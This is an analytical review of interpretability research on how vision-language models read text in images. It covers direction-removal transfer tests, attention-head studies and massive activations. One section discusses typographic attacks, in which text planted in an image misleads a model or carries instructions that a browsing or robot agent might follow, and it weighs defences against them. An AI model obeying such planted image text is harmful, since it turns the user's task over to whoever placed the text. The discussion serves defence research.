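Steinberg and Gal tested whether directions that remove reading on photographs of road signs and food packets also affect reading of other text, such as charts and handwritten notes. They projected out the same directions they had learned on EgoTextVQA while four of their five models answered questions from OCRBench and InfoVQA. Accuracy fell on both datasets, and they conclude that the models process text from very different images along shared pathways. Some of the losses are too large to be chance, but the two largest come from layers where the removal may have damaged much more than reading.

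### How the text differs

The text in EgoTextVQA's driving and household videos is often hard to see, and *Reinforcing Egocentric Spatial Perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists motion blur, partly visible words and cluttered backgrounds among the difficulties. Many questions, such as where to go for a dentist, require more than transcribing text, and Zhou and colleagues report that only about 45% of the answers contain the exact words in the scene. Steinberg and Gal don't explain how they chose their still images.

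*OCRBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) contains 1,000 questions from five tasks. In 300 of them, the model transcribes a word or number. The text may be handwritten, in artistic lettering, or a real word with its letters shuffled. Another 200 questions concern text in scenes or on book covers, 200 concern documents, charts and infographics, and 200 ask for a particular entry on a receipt, form or nutrition label. The last 100 ask the model to convert handwritten formulas into LaTeX, a typesetting language. Steinberg and Gal describe the benchmark as covering "regular, irregular, and artistic text", which fits only 150 of the 1,000 questions, so they may have used only part of the benchmark.

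*InfographicVQA* (Mathew, Bagal and colleagues, 2021) introduced InfoVQA, a dataset of 30,035 questions about 5,485 infographics collected from the web. Designers made the infographics on a computer, so the text is usually sharp, but each contains 218 text tokens on average, compared with 12 for an image in TextVQA, a dataset of everyday photographs. Some questions also require counting, sorting or arithmetic. According to *ICDAR 2021 Competition on Document Visual Question Answering* (2021), the organisers deliberately put less emphasis on questions that a model could answer from the text alone. A model could therefore do badly on InfoVQA because it can't read the words, or because it can read them but no longer follows the layout.

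The two new datasets also overlap slightly, because 50 of the OCRBench questions come from InfoVQA.

### How much of the loss carries over

The table shows the largest loss of accuracy for each model on each dataset, in percentage points, and the layer where it occurred. The percentages give the loss on the new dataset as a share of the loss on EgoTextVQA.

| Model | EgoTextVQA | OCRBench | Share of EgoTextVQA loss | InfoVQA | Share of EgoTextVQA loss |
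|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 69.6 (layer 18) | 30.8 (layer 30) | 44% | 22.0 (layer 4) | 32% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 62.4 (layer 26) | 20.0 (layer 26) | 32% | 72.0 (layer 26) | 115% |
| Phi-4 | 44.3 (layer 8) | 4.0 (layer 1) | 9% | 18.0 (layer 10) | 41% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 75.3 (layer 2) | 69.0 (layer 2) | 92% | 29.0 (layer 17) | 39% |

In five of the eight cases, the loss on the new dataset is between 30% and 45% of the original loss. Steinberg and Gal write that all models show substantial suppression of reading. Each model in the table does have a substantial loss on at least one dataset, but Phi-4 loses only 4.0 points on OCRBench. The table omits Qwen3-VL-8B, so "all models" means four of the five.

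A loss of 4.0 points could easily be chance. All four InfoVQA losses are whole percentages, and so are three of the four on OCRBench, as they would be if most of these tests used 100 questions. Steinberg and Gal say they used complete datasets, but the validation part of InfoVQA alone has 2,801 questions. Suppose that removing a direction from Phi-4 didn't affect its ability to read, but changed whether four borderline answers were right, each equally likely to get better or worse. The chance that all four would get worse is 1 in 16 at any one layer, and 1 − (15/16)³², or 87%, for at least one of 32 independent layers. The real chance would be lower, because neighbouring layers aren't independent and Steinberg and Gal may not have tested all 32, but it would still be far from negligible. The other losses are much too large to explain this way.

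The drop in percentage points also depends on the model's starting accuracy, and Steinberg and Gal give only one for the new data, 72% for Phi-4 on InfoVQA. Phi-4 lost a quarter of its accuracy on InfoVQA and 60% on EgoTextVQA, where it started at 73.7%. For Qwen3-VL-4B, *Qianfan-OCR* (2026) reports an OCRBench score of 873 out of 1,000. If Steinberg and Gal's version of the test was about as hard, the model lost roughly 35% of its accuracy and still answered more than half of the questions correctly. On EgoTextVQA, it lost between 70% and 81% of its accuracy.

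The effect could also differ greatly among OCRBench's five tasks, which an average would not show. If Steinberg and Gal used all 1,000 questions, a loss of 30.8 points is 308 fewer correct answers. All 308 could come from the 500 questions about transcribing words and about text in scenes. The directions would then transfer to text resembling road signs but not to documents. A loss spread over all five tasks, which is also possible, would be much better evidence of a shared pathway. Separate scores for each task would distinguish these possibilities.

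### Different layers for different datasets

Each loss in the table is the largest over the layers tested. Choosing the layer after seeing the results favours large losses on all three datasets, but a bigger problem is that the losses can describe different directions, because each layer has its own principal components. The three losses for Qwen3-VL-4B, at layers 18, 30 and 4, come from removing three different sets of vectors. All three sets were learned from EgoTextVQA photographs, but the table doesn't show that the directions responsible for the large loss on EgoTextVQA have any effect on the other datasets. Removing them at layer 18 lowers the score by at most 30.8 points on OCRBench and 22.0 on InfoVQA, since those are the largest losses at any layer tested.

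The paper also doesn't say how many components Steinberg and Gal removed in the transfer test. In their main experiments, removing five at layer 18 of Qwen3-VL-4B lowered accuracy on EgoTextVQA by 72.7 points, which is more than the supposed maximum of 69.6, so the transfer test presumably used a different number.

Steinberg and Gal recognise that the most sensitive layer moves. They say they tested whether the directions transfer, not whether the bottleneck does, and suggest that different kinds of text depend on different stages of processing. This is reasonable, but it weakens other parts of their account. They write that a dataset's properties shift the peak within a band of layers set by the architecture, yet layers 4, 18 and 30 are 11%, 50% and 83% of the way through the network. They also write that Qwen3-VL-4B finishes passing on text by layer 20, which is hard to reconcile with layer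 30 being the most damaging place to intervene on OCRBench. In their favour, they report that when they average the losses over thirds of the network, the Qwen models are most sensitive in the middle on both EgoTextVQA and OCRBench, so the peak at layer 30 may be isolated.

The layer's position also affects what a loss means. Qwen3-VL-2B has 28 layers, so by layer 26 its next word is almost determined. The difference there between a photograph with text and its painted copy probably reflects the answers the model is about to give, for example a shop's name for the photograph and a remark that no sign is visible for the copy. Removing that difference could disrupt the answer even if the model had read the text correctly. If the late peak reflects output formatting, as Steinberg and Gal suggest, the same removal could also spoil answers to questions that involve no reading.

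The results for Qwen3-VL-2B are evidence against a complete breakdown. Removing the directions at layer 26 lowers its score by 72.0 points on InfoVQA but only 20.0 on OCRBench, and a model that could no longer answer anything should fail on both. But the most common answers in InfoVQA are numbers, while many OCRBench questions ask for a word, so damage to the model's ability to output numbers could look like damage to reading on InfoVQA. Asking the model to count objects, or to answer a typed question with no image, while the layer-26 directions are removed would help to settle this. Steinberg and Gal tested the 2B model on other visual tasks only with removals at layers 12 to 16.

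Nearly all of the transfer results have the same gap. Of the eight losses on new datasets, only InternVL's 69.0-point loss on OCRBench comes from a layer where Steinberg and Gal also measured how removing PC1 at that layer alone affected other tasks. Removing PC1 at that layer, layer 2, also badly damaged InternVL's answers to spatial and general questions. The most impressive transfer to OCRBench could therefore be mostly a general loss of visual ability.

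InternVL's smaller loss of 29.0 points on InfoVQA, at layer 17, may be better evidence because removing components from its middle layers does much less harm to other visual tasks. However, removing three components across layers 17 to 24 still lowered spatial accuracy by 15.7 points. Infographics often require a model to match labels to parts of a picture, so a loss of spatial ability could account for some of the 29.0-point drop.

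The layers agree best for Phi-4 on InfoVQA, where the largest loss occurs at layer 10, close to layer 8 on EgoTextVQA. Accuracy stays at its normal level when Steinberg and Gal intervene at layers 20 and 28, so it is unlikely that just any projection at any depth would cause the loss. But removing components at layer 8 lowered Phi-4's accuracy by about 13 points on both spatial and general questions. Its 18.0-point loss on InfoVQA is not much larger, so much of that loss may be unrelated to reading.

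### Comparisons that would support a transfer claim

The size of a transferred loss has to be judged against the losses that other removals cause on the same dataset. A strong claim of transfer would need most of the following comparisons.

| Comparison | What it would show | In Steinberg and Gal's study |
|---|---|---|
| Remove directions learned on the new dataset itself | Roughly how large the loss would be if transfer were perfect | Not reported |
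| Remove random or generic components on the new dataset | How large a loss unrelated directions cause | Reported for EgoTextVQA only |
| Learn directions on the new dataset and remove them on EgoTextVQA | Whether transfer works both ways | Not reported |
| Test questions about the new images that need no reading | Whether the loss is specific to reading | Not reported |
| Choose the layer on EgoTextVQA and keep it | Whether the same direction transfers | Shown in a graph, without the numbers |

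The first comparison could change how every figure is interpreted. A 4-point loss from transferred directions would be nearly perfect transfer if directions learned on OCRBench itself lowered Phi-4's accuracy by only 5 points, but a failure if they lowered it by 60. Steinberg and Gal say that painting out text works well on infographics but less reliably on dense documents, so they could probably have learned directions on InfoVQA, though some parts of OCRBench would be harder.

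The directions used for the lower reference must have a real effect on the activations, which rules out random vectors. The leading components of ordinary activations on the new dataset would be a demanding choice, and the components that Steinberg and Gal found by painting over regions without text would be a less demanding one. Steinberg and Gal don't report removing those components on OCRBench or InfoVQA, where an intervention that is harmless on street photographs might do harm.

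Testing transfer in reverse, from infographics to photographs, would show whether one set of directions includes the other. The model might use all the same directions for infographics as for road signs, plus others for layout. If so, directions learned from infographics should work well on photographs, while directions learned from photographs would remove only part of what the model needs for infographics. If the model instead relied on a common pathway equally for both, the results would be similar each way.

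The fourth comparison would take fairly little work, because Mathew and colleagues labelled the questions in their validation set by the evidence they require. One category covers visual and layout questions, such as whether a hat is brown or black. Some of these also involve reading, but a researcher could pick out the ones that don't and compare the losses on them with the losses on questions about text, using the same infographics. If the transferred directions carry text, the model should still answer questions like the one about the hat correctly.

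### How a change of inputs can lower transfer

A small transferred loss is also ambiguous. The model might read infographics and road signs along separate pathways, or it might use the same pathway for both, but the direction learned from one kind of image is slightly wrong for the other.

Small errors in a direction matter more than one might expect. Suppose that text in an infographic shifts an activation by an amount s along a unit vector u, and that v is the unit vector learned from photographs. Projecting out v leaves

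s(u − (u·v)v), which has length s√(1 − (u·v)²).

If u and v are identical, nothing remains. If their dot product is 0.9, 44% of the shift remains, and later layers may be able to read the text from that. A dot product of 0.9 would be a very close match in 2,560 dimensions, so a model could use almost the same direction for both kinds of text and still lose much less accuracy on one of them. The percentages in the table of losses therefore don't measure how much of a pathway the datasets share.

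Paris and Finn (2026), in *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity*, found a way to estimate how much a change of inputs contributes to poor transfer. They studied which directions in language models' activations help predict brain recordings from three datasets, in which people listened to a podcast, watched a film or listened to spoken stories. For each dataset, they used reduced-rank regression, which picks out the few directions most useful for predicting the recordings. Tens of these directions predicted the recordings about as well as the full activations did, while PCA on the activations generally needed hundreds.

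Paris and Finn then took the directions from one dataset, projected another dataset's activations onto them, and fitted a new regression to the second dataset's recordings. This keeps a subspace instead of removing it, so it tests whether the subspace still contains useful information. They tested every pair of datasets, with each dataset in a pair serving once as the target. Directions learned on the target were the upper reference, and transferred principal components were the lower one. The transferred directions always needed more dimensions than those learned on the target to recover the same share of predictive performance, but they always did better than the transferred components. This supports a partly shared subspace, which Steinberg and Gal's table can't do.

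Paris and Finn also used PCA to measure input shift. PCA finds its components from the model's activations on the words people heard, without using the brain recordings. If components from one dataset do worse on another than that dataset's own components, the change of words must be the cause, because the recordings and the final regression are of the same kind in both cases. They found such a gap in every comparison. The gap also correlated with the loss of transfer for the brain-predictive directions, at 0.58 across 184 combinations of model, layer and dataset pair.

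Squaring that correlation gives about 0.34, so input shift statistically accounts for roughly a third of the variation in transfer loss. The 184 points include several layers of the same models on the same datasets, so they are far from independent. Paris and Finn note that differences in recording method and preprocessing could also contribute, and they don't claim that input shift explains the whole loss.

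A similar test would be easy for text reading. One could run PCA on ordinary activations from EgoTextVQA and InfoVQA, without painting anything out, and compare how much of the variance in InfoVQA is explained by the EgoTextVQA components and by InfoVQA's own. The gap is probably large, because infographics contain much more text than photographs and look very different. If models with a larger gap also showed less transfer of the reading directions, separate pathways would be a less convincing explanation for the small losses. But with only four models, a correlation would be weak evidence unless the comparison also covered many layers and more datasets.

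### Hidden instructions in images

Steinberg and Gal suggest that their method could help defend models against typographic attacks, in which someone places misleading text in an image. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) gives the example of a model that classifies a cat labelled "Goose" as a goose. The danger is greater for a model that browses the web or controls a robot, because it could follow instructions written in an image. If one set of directions represented all such text, a developer could remove those directions once and protect the model against attacks on road signs, posters and web pages.

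The transfer test contains no attacks, so it doesn't show whether removing the directions would work as a defence. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* defines the aim of a defence based on a model's internals as making the model as robust as possible while losing as little performance as possible on clean images. Measuring that requires both attacked and unattacked images. *Dyslexify* (2025) uses both to test CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. Switching off attention heads that carry text improved accuracy by up to 22.06% on images with misleading labels and lowered it by less than 1% on the ordinary versions. The paper recommends the resulting models for uses where the risk from manipulated text outweighs the value of reading it.

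That condition rules out many of the uses that worry Steinberg and Gal. An agent that browses the web has to read buttons, prices and menus, and it may see many of them only in screenshots. The directions they found distinguish images with text from images without it, and nothing about how they found them would make the directions separate a malicious instruction from a price. They also say their safety implications apply mainly to sparse text in scenes, and the text on a web page is usually much denser.

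The directions transfer only partially, so Qwen3-VL-4B probably still answers more than half of the OCRBench questions correctly after the most damaging single-layer removal. An attacker could make the text larger or clearer, and might need to succeed only once. The developer would also have to choose a layer without knowing what kind of text to expect. Intervening at many layers might block more of the text, but with more damage to ordinary vision.

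*QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) describes a defence that does not need access to a model's activations. It locates text in an image that is likely to influence the answer, replaces it with two different pieces of irrelevant text, and checks whether the model's answers to the two edited images agree. The paper reports a recovery rate of 67.9–75.0% and a harm rate of 0.5–1.1% across four models. Removing directions would need comparable rates to be competitive, and it requires access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have.

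In Shalankin's experiment, described earlier, Qwen3-VL-8B repeated the rating printed on a photograph every time. A simple, direct test would be to remove Steinberg and Gal's directions from the model and repeat the experiment. The directions could be useful for defence if the model then gave these photographs the ratings it normally gives them without the printed instruction, and its ratings of unmarked photographs did not change.

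## Attention heads and document models: is there one shared pathway for reading?

Steinberg and Gal infer from the losses on OCRBench and InfoVQA that their models have "shared text-processing pathways". A pathway consists of the attention heads and MLPs that take text from the image tokens and carry it to the answer. A direction is only a line in activation space along which those components can write, so two datasets can share a direction even if the model uses different heads and MLPs to read the text in each.

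The residual stream is a running sum, so an activation's coordinate along any direction v is the sum of what each component has added along v. Suppose that heads A and B add 5 and 1 to this coordinate when the model reads a road sign, and 1 and 5 when it reads an infographic. The coordinate is 6 in both cases, and projecting out v removes all of it, so the direction transfers perfectly even though head A contributes most of the coordinate for road signs and head B contributes most of it for infographics. Later components may also use the coordinate differently. One might copy a word because of it, while another might use it to determine whether the question has an answer.

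An attention head can write along many directions, so the same head could process both road signs and infographics but write the results along different directions. A principal component found on one dataset would then transfer poorly to the other, even though the same head processes both. To find out whether there is a shared pathway, researchers have to examine the attention heads and other model components directly.

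### Heads that read and heads that retrieve

When a model generates a token, each attention head assigns a weight to every earlier position and copies information mainly from the positions with the largest weights. A head involved in reading should put its largest weight on the part of the image that shows the word the model is writing.

In *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that read text in images. They took a standard text-retrieval test, in which the model has to find a short fact, such as a passkey, in a long text, and rendered the text as a series of 2 to 12 images. A head's score is the share of the answer's tokens that the model got right while the head's largest attention weight fell on an image patch overlapping the answer. Reading heads had to score above 0.1 both on average and in at least 10%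 of 1,200 test cases. Text-retrieval heads score above 0.1 on the original typed version, where the largest weight has to fall on the exact token that the model copies.

Baek and colleagues found an average of 91.3% more reading heads than text-retrieval heads. They compared the two sets by Jaccard similarity, the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The similarity was 0.347 in Qwen2-VL-7B and 0.133 in InternVL2-8B, and they conclude that the two kinds of head are clearly distinct.

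They also switched off the 20 highest-scoring heads of each kind. The table gives F1 scores, which measure the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. DocVQA and its multi-page version contain questions about images of documents, while Natural Questions and HotpotQA provide the evidence as typed text.

| Model | Heads switched off | DocVQA | Multi-page DocVQA | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
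|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | None | 76.3 | 69.1 | 58.0 | 49.6 |
| | Reading | 59.7 | 47.7 | 56.8 | 47.5 |
| | Text retrieval | 67.1 | 62.4 | 36.4 | 37.3 |
| | Random | 75.1 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 48.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | None | 39.1 | 35.0 | 58.3 | 35.8 |
| | Reading | 24.2 | 20.7 | 56.6 | 34.8 |
| | Text retrieval | 38.2 | 36.1 | 58.9 | 25.7 |
| | Random | 38.3 | 34.6 | 57.6 | 33.5 |

In InternVL2-8B, reading documents and retrieving from typed text depend on nearly separate sets of heads. Switching off the reading heads hurts performance on documents but barely affects typed text, and switching off the text-retrieval heads hurts performance on HotpotQA but not on documents. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the separation holds only for the reading heads, because switching off the text-retrieval heads also lowers the DocVQA score by 9.2 points.

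Huangfu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Recognition*, reached almost the opposite conclusion. They had models transcribe whole images of text, tables and formulas, and scored the heads much as Baek and colleagues did. In Qwen2-VL-2B, 13 of the top 20 heads for reading text were also among the top 20 text-retrieval heads, as were 17 of the top 20 for tables and 15 of the top 20 for formulas. In Qwen3-VL-2B, the overlaps were 15, 15 and 13. The two models have 336 and 448 heads, so two random sets of 20 would share about one.

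Removing heads of one kind also damaged the other ability. Without its top 20 text-retrieval heads, Qwen2-VL-2B's error rate in transcribing text (the share of characters needing correction) rose from 0.11 to 0.62. Without its top 20 reading heads, its recall of a sentence hidden in typed text fell from 0.91 to between 0.25 and 0.40, depending on the kind of image used to rank the heads. The effects in Qwen3-VL-2B were less consistent. Removing 20 reading heads did not change its recall of typed text. Removing 27 lowered recall from 1.00 to 0.41 with the table ranking, 0.34 with the formula ranking, and 0.97 with the plain-text ranking.

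### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

Much of the reading pathway seems to be shared. Applying the 0.1 thresholds to Qwen2-VL-2B, Huangfu and colleagues report that 92.3% of the heads that read plain text are also text-retrieval heads. That is 12 of 13 heads, and the model has 31 text-retrieval heads, so the Jaccard similarity of the two sets is 12/(13 + 31 − 12), or 0.375. This is close to the 0.347 that Baek and colleagues took as a sign of distinctness. The 92.3% is much higher because it excludes the 19 text-retrieval heads that don't read plain text.

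If Qwen2-VL-7B has 91.3% more reading heads than text-retrieval heads, the Jaccard similarity between the two sets can't exceed 1/1.913, or 0.52, even if every text-retrieval head is also a reading head. A similarity of 0.347 would then mean that about three quarters of the text-retrieval heads are also reading heads. The same calculation gives about a third for InternVL2-8B. These shares are rough because the 91.3% is an average over several models, but both are far above chance.

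Some of the disagreement remains. InternVL2-8B has less overlap and reads documents just as well without its top text-retrieval heads, and Huangfu and colleagues looked for overlap only in Qwen models. The removal experiments also differ in ways unrelated to the definition of a head. Twenty heads are about 6% of those in Qwen2-VL-2B but a much smaller share in the 7B model. A model may also already know the answers to some Natural Questions, but it can't know a sentence that the experimenter has just hidden in a text. Reading most likely relies partly on heads that copy from any source, to a degree that varies from model to model.

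To see what the shared heads carry, Huangfu and colleagues made pairs of images that differed in a single character, such as a 3 in one and an 8 in the other. They ran Qwen2-VL-2B on one image, kept each shared head's attention weights, and replaced only the information that the head copied from the changed character with the corresponding information from the other image. For plain text, this shifted the model's scores towards the other character by 4.5 on average. The shift was 0.7 for random heads in the same layers, and 0.00 when they replaced information from elsewhere in the image. These heads therefore carry the character's identity. But the model still answered with the original character, so other components must carry it too, or the model must have several chances to recover it.

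In the same study, 12 of Qwen2-VL-2B's heads are in the top 20 for text, tables and formulas alike. Among three models that specialise in OCR, the number is 11 for GLM-OCR, 16 for MinerU2.5 and 14 for PaddleOCR-VL-1.6. This overlap is better evidence of a shared pathway than the cross-dataset drops in accuracy, because it identifies particular components. However, the comparison covers only documents, and reading text in a street photograph might rely on other heads.

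The case is weakest for tables. Removing the top 20 table-reading heads from the ordinary Qwen3-VL-2B lowered its table score by 0.280, but removing random sets of heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.227 and 0.283 on average. Removing almost any set of that size seriously impairs the model's table reading.

Huangfu and colleagues then trained both Qwen models further on 12,000 OCR examples and ranked the heads again. For each kind of image, 17 to 20 of the top 20 heads stayed the same, but their relative importance changed. They conclude that specialised training mostly reweights heads that the model already uses for reading. This conclusion is convincing for light training like theirs, which adjusted a small set of added weights over two passes through the data, but less so for models trained on OCR for much longer.

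### The same heads can name things other than text

In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) scored attention heads by their outputs instead of by where they attend. They printed random English words on photographs and asked four models to transcribe them. They converted each head's output directly into next-token probabilities and recorded the probability of the correct word. Replacing the outputs of the highest-scoring 10% of heads with their averages left the models unable to do the task. Doing the same to random heads in late layers had less effect.

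These heads also respond to parts of an image that contain no text. When Feucht and colleagues forced the top heads in Qwen3-VL-8B to attend to a bird's wing instead of a printed word, the model answered "feathers". In Qwen3-VL-2B, the same heads attend to a subtitle when the model has to transcribe it and to a cartoon mouse when the question is about the animal. Feucht and colleagues therefore call them verbalization heads. They also combined the heads' weights into a single matrix and used its approximate inverse to find directions for individual concepts. Swapping two of these directions in the image tokens made Qwen3-VL-2B describe an ant as an iPod resting on a plant stem.

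Reading may then be one use of a more general route from images to words. Huangfu and colleagues found that removing the heads shared by reading and text retrieval lowered accuracy on questions about whether an object is present by at most 0.56 percentage points, not significantly more than removing random heads. This doesn't rule out a general route, because the model can answer those questions with yes or no and never has to name what it sees. The counting questions that Steinberg and Gal used have the same limitation. Asking a model to name objects while projecting out their text directions would show whether those directions are specific to reading or are used more generally to put images into words.

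The number of "reading heads" depends heavily on the criterion used to identify them. Feucht and colleagues need 10% of all heads. *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) reports that 1.7–2.6% of heads are responsible for matching a description to a region of an image. Steinberg and Gal removed 93 heads, selected by ranking heads on their attention to text relative to background. The criterion can also affect where the heads appear to be. Scoring heads by the words they write favours late layers, because a head in an earlier layer can pass on information that later layers then turn into a word.

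### Three document models, measured without intervention

Bouwens (2026), in *Low-Dimensional Document Structure Subspaces in Specialized vs. Emergent OCR Models*, compared three whole models instead of individual attention heads. GLM-OCR and PaddleOCR-VL specialise in reading documents, while Qwen3.5-2B is a general vision-language model. Bouwens ran PCA on each model's representations of 300 document images. PC1 explains 84.0% of the variance in PaddleOCR-VL, the highest of the three, and 63.7% in Qwen3.5-2B, the lowest.

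Bouwens also reports effective rank, which estimates how many components the variance is spread over. If pᵢ is the share of variance explained by component i, the usual definition is

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

Four components with equal shares have an effective rank of 4. One component with 84% of the variance and five with 3.2% each have an effective rank of 2.0, which is the value for PaddleOCR-VL. Qwen3.5-2B has 3.8. (Another common measure, 1/Σpᵢ², can't be the one behind these figures, since it can't exceed 1.4 when PC1 explains 84%.)

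Bouwens's 84.0% isn't comparable with Steinberg and Gal's 72.9%. Steinberg and Gal subtracted activations on images without text, whereas all of Bouwens's images are documents. So PC1 here describes how documents differ from one another, possibly just in the amount of text on a page.

PaddleOCR-VL scores 0.774 on Bouwens's index of modularity, GLM-OCR 0.715 and Qwen3.5-2B 0.704. Bouwens notes that both specialised models score higher than the general one, Qwen3.5-2B. But GLM-OCR is only 0.011 above Qwen3.5-2B and 0.059 below PaddleOCR-VL, so these three models are weak evidence that specialisation causes the higher scores.

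The result closest to a claim of shared pathways is that all three pairs of models have a similarity above 0.90. The measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares how similar each pair of documents is in one model with how similar that pair is in the other. A score of 1 means that the patterns of similarity match completely. Large components dominate the common linear version of CKA, so a score above 0.90 could reflect a single shared property of the documents. For example, if PaddleOCR-VL and Qwen3.5-2B placed the documents identically along PC1 and had nothing else in common, they would still score about 0.97, assuming the rest of each model's variance were spread evenly over enough components to match its effective rank.

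None of these measurements involved changing an activation, so they leave open whether any of the models needs PC1 to read.

### Comparing one head on two datasets

A closer comparison would collect one component's outputs on two datasets and test whether they occupy the same subspace. Comparing only the first principal components can mislead. Suppose a head's outputs have PC1 = (1, 0, 0) and PC2 = (0, 1, 0) on one dataset, and PC1 = (0, 0.6, 0.8) and PC2 = (1, 0, 0) on another. The two PC1s are at right angles, but the subspaces spanned by each pair of components share the direction (1, 0, 0).

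Principal angles avoid this problem. The first is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. The next is the smallest such angle between vectors perpendicular to the pair already chosen, and so on. In the example, the best match is (1, 0, 0) with itself, at 0°. The remaining vectors, (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8), have a dot product of 0.6, so the angle between them is about 53°. The subspaces share one direction and differ substantially in the other. The same calculation on directions learned from EgoTextVQA and InfoVQA would measure how much the two sets of text directions overlap at a given layer.

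In *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) used a simplified version that matches individual principal components, weights the matches by importance and produces a score from 0 to 1. The score can understate the overlap, because two identical planes score below 1 if PCA chooses different axes within them. They used it to compare ImageNet photographs with 13 other datasets in the heads of several image models, including OpenCLIP, which matches images with descriptions. In OpenCLIP, heads in early layers produced nearly the same subspaces on every dataset, as one would expect if they extract simple visual patterns. In the last layers, only a few heads stood out for each dataset.

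One of these, head 10 in layer 23, seems to specialise in numbers. It is highly active both on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and on SVHN, a set of house numbers in street photographs. This is close to the claim about text reading, since the same component responds to the same content in very different images. Basile and colleagues also included images of random noise as a control. Some of the other heads that were active on both sets of digits, such as head 1 in the same layer, also responded to noise, so without the control they would have looked like shared number heads.

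A separate test of usefulness added up the outputs of only 5% of the heads and discarded the direct contributions of everything else. With heads chosen for each dataset from labelled examples, OpenCLIP's accuracy rose from 54% to 85% on MNIST and from 41% to 53% on SVHN, while random heads gave about 25% on both. A small set of heads is enough for the final step of recognising digits, although those heads still received input from the whole network below them. An experiment that chooses the heads on MNIST and tests them on SVHN is still missing.

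### A head can pass three tests and fail the fourth

*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) shows why that last step is needed. The paper studies heads in three language models that answer typed questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and clock times. It separates four findings that researchers often treat as one: removing a head hurts performance on the task, a probe can read the task from the head's activation, restoring the activation recovers performance, and moving the activation to another prompt transfers the computation.

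Time arithmetic in Qwen2.5-7B is a favourable case. Removing five heads lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 1.875, so its probability typically fell to about 15% of its former value. The largest drop on any other task was 0.486. Probes could decode the task type from the selected heads. For the most important head, restoring its normal activation while the model processed the prompt repaired 82% of the damage.

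Quirke then took this head's activation from a donor prompt that asked for addition and put it into one that asked for subtraction. The log-probability of the donor prompt's answer rose by 1.209, but it rose by 1.338 when both prompts asked for the same computation, and unrelated wrong answers also became more likely. The head apparently carries general context from the prompt, which the model needs for time arithmetic, but not an instruction to add.

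In Llama 3 8B, restoring a head that matters for questions about digits repaired all of the damage, but moving it to another prompt changed the log-probability by only 0.001. All eight heads and groups of heads that passed the repair test during prompt processing failed the transfer test. Quirke doesn't conclude that no head carries a portable computation. The full set of controls covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The method did detect a known task direction in Qwen when the prompt left the task open, raising success from 27% to 80%, but that direction had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for something else. Some of the failures could therefore mean that the method is too weak to override a clear instruction.

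The corresponding test for reading would use a road sign that says "EXIT" and an infographic in which the correct answer is "SALES". An experimenter would copy the reading heads' outputs from the road sign run into the infographic run and check whether the model answered "EXIT". Copying from a road sign that says "SALES" would show the effect of changing the image alone, and copying the outputs of random heads would show the effect of a disturbance of the same size. If the answer followed the copied word in both directions and across many pairs, the same heads would be carrying words from both kinds of image in a form that the rest of the model can use. The single-character experiment by Huangfu and colleagues is the closest so far, but its two images were otherwise identical and the model's answer did not change. Quirke counts a transfer as successful only if the answer changes.

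## Massive activations: a first component that holds most of the variance but little content

Quirke's experiments suggest that a model can depend on a head that carries general context but no part of the computation that can be transferred. The first principal component of a language model's ordinary activations is often a more extreme case. It can hold over 99% of the variance, and removing it can severely damage the model's performance, but it contains almost no information about the text. The variance a component explains and the performance lost by removing it are therefore not good evidence that it carries content until this kind of component has been ruled out.

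### A few enormous values

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) examined individual entries of the residual stream in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*. In LLaMA2-7B, a short sentence produces about 40,000 entries at a middle layer. Their median size is about 0.2, but up to four are in the hundreds or thousands. The researchers call an entry a massive activation if its size exceeds 100 and is at least roughly 1,000 times the median. Here "activation" means one number, not the whole vector.

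These entries always occur at the same two coordinates, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. Their values barely depend on the text. Over 100 long passages, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 69.0% to 36.8%. Setting them to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.9%, so the model evidently relies on them only as constants.

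*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces where massive activations come from. One or two early MLPs write them, the residual stream carries them through the middle layers, and a few late layers cancel them by adding the opposite values. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, they appear in the seventh layer and disappear in the last two. Of the tokens in its vocabulary, 99.9% trigger them when placed first in a prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention module applies the same fixed transformation to it in every prompt, and this pushes its vector towards a direction that the MLP strongly amplifies.

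The tokens with massive activations are usually also attention sinks, which receive a large share of the attention whatever their content. The model rescales every vector to a standard length before each attention module. If the same few entries dominate a vector, it comes out nearly identical whatever the token was, and attention heads can use it as a default target when they have nothing useful to attend to. But sinks don't strictly require massive activations. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a model with extra normalisation, the largest values fell from 3,818 to 520 while their measure of sinks hardly changed.

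### How they take over the first component

Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 along some coordinate and the other 99 have 0. The variance along that coordinate is 0.01 × 0.99 × 1,000², or 9,900. If all the other coordinates together have a variance of 500, this coordinate accounts for 9,900/10,400, or 95%, of the total, and PC1 points almost exactly along it, whatever the text is about. Centring barely helps, because subtracting the mean of 10 still leaves the one token at 990.

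Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured PC1's share of the variance in ten language models and found that it was between 70% and 99.9% in the middle layers. In Pythia-160M, a small model with 12 layers numbered from 0, the share is 5% in the input embeddings, 10% after layer 0, 21% after layer 1, 59% after layer 2 and 93% after layer 3. It stays above 90% until layer 7 and drops to 6% after the final normalisation. In three copies of the model with random weights, PC1 holds about 4% to 5% at every layer on the same texts, so its dominance must come from training.

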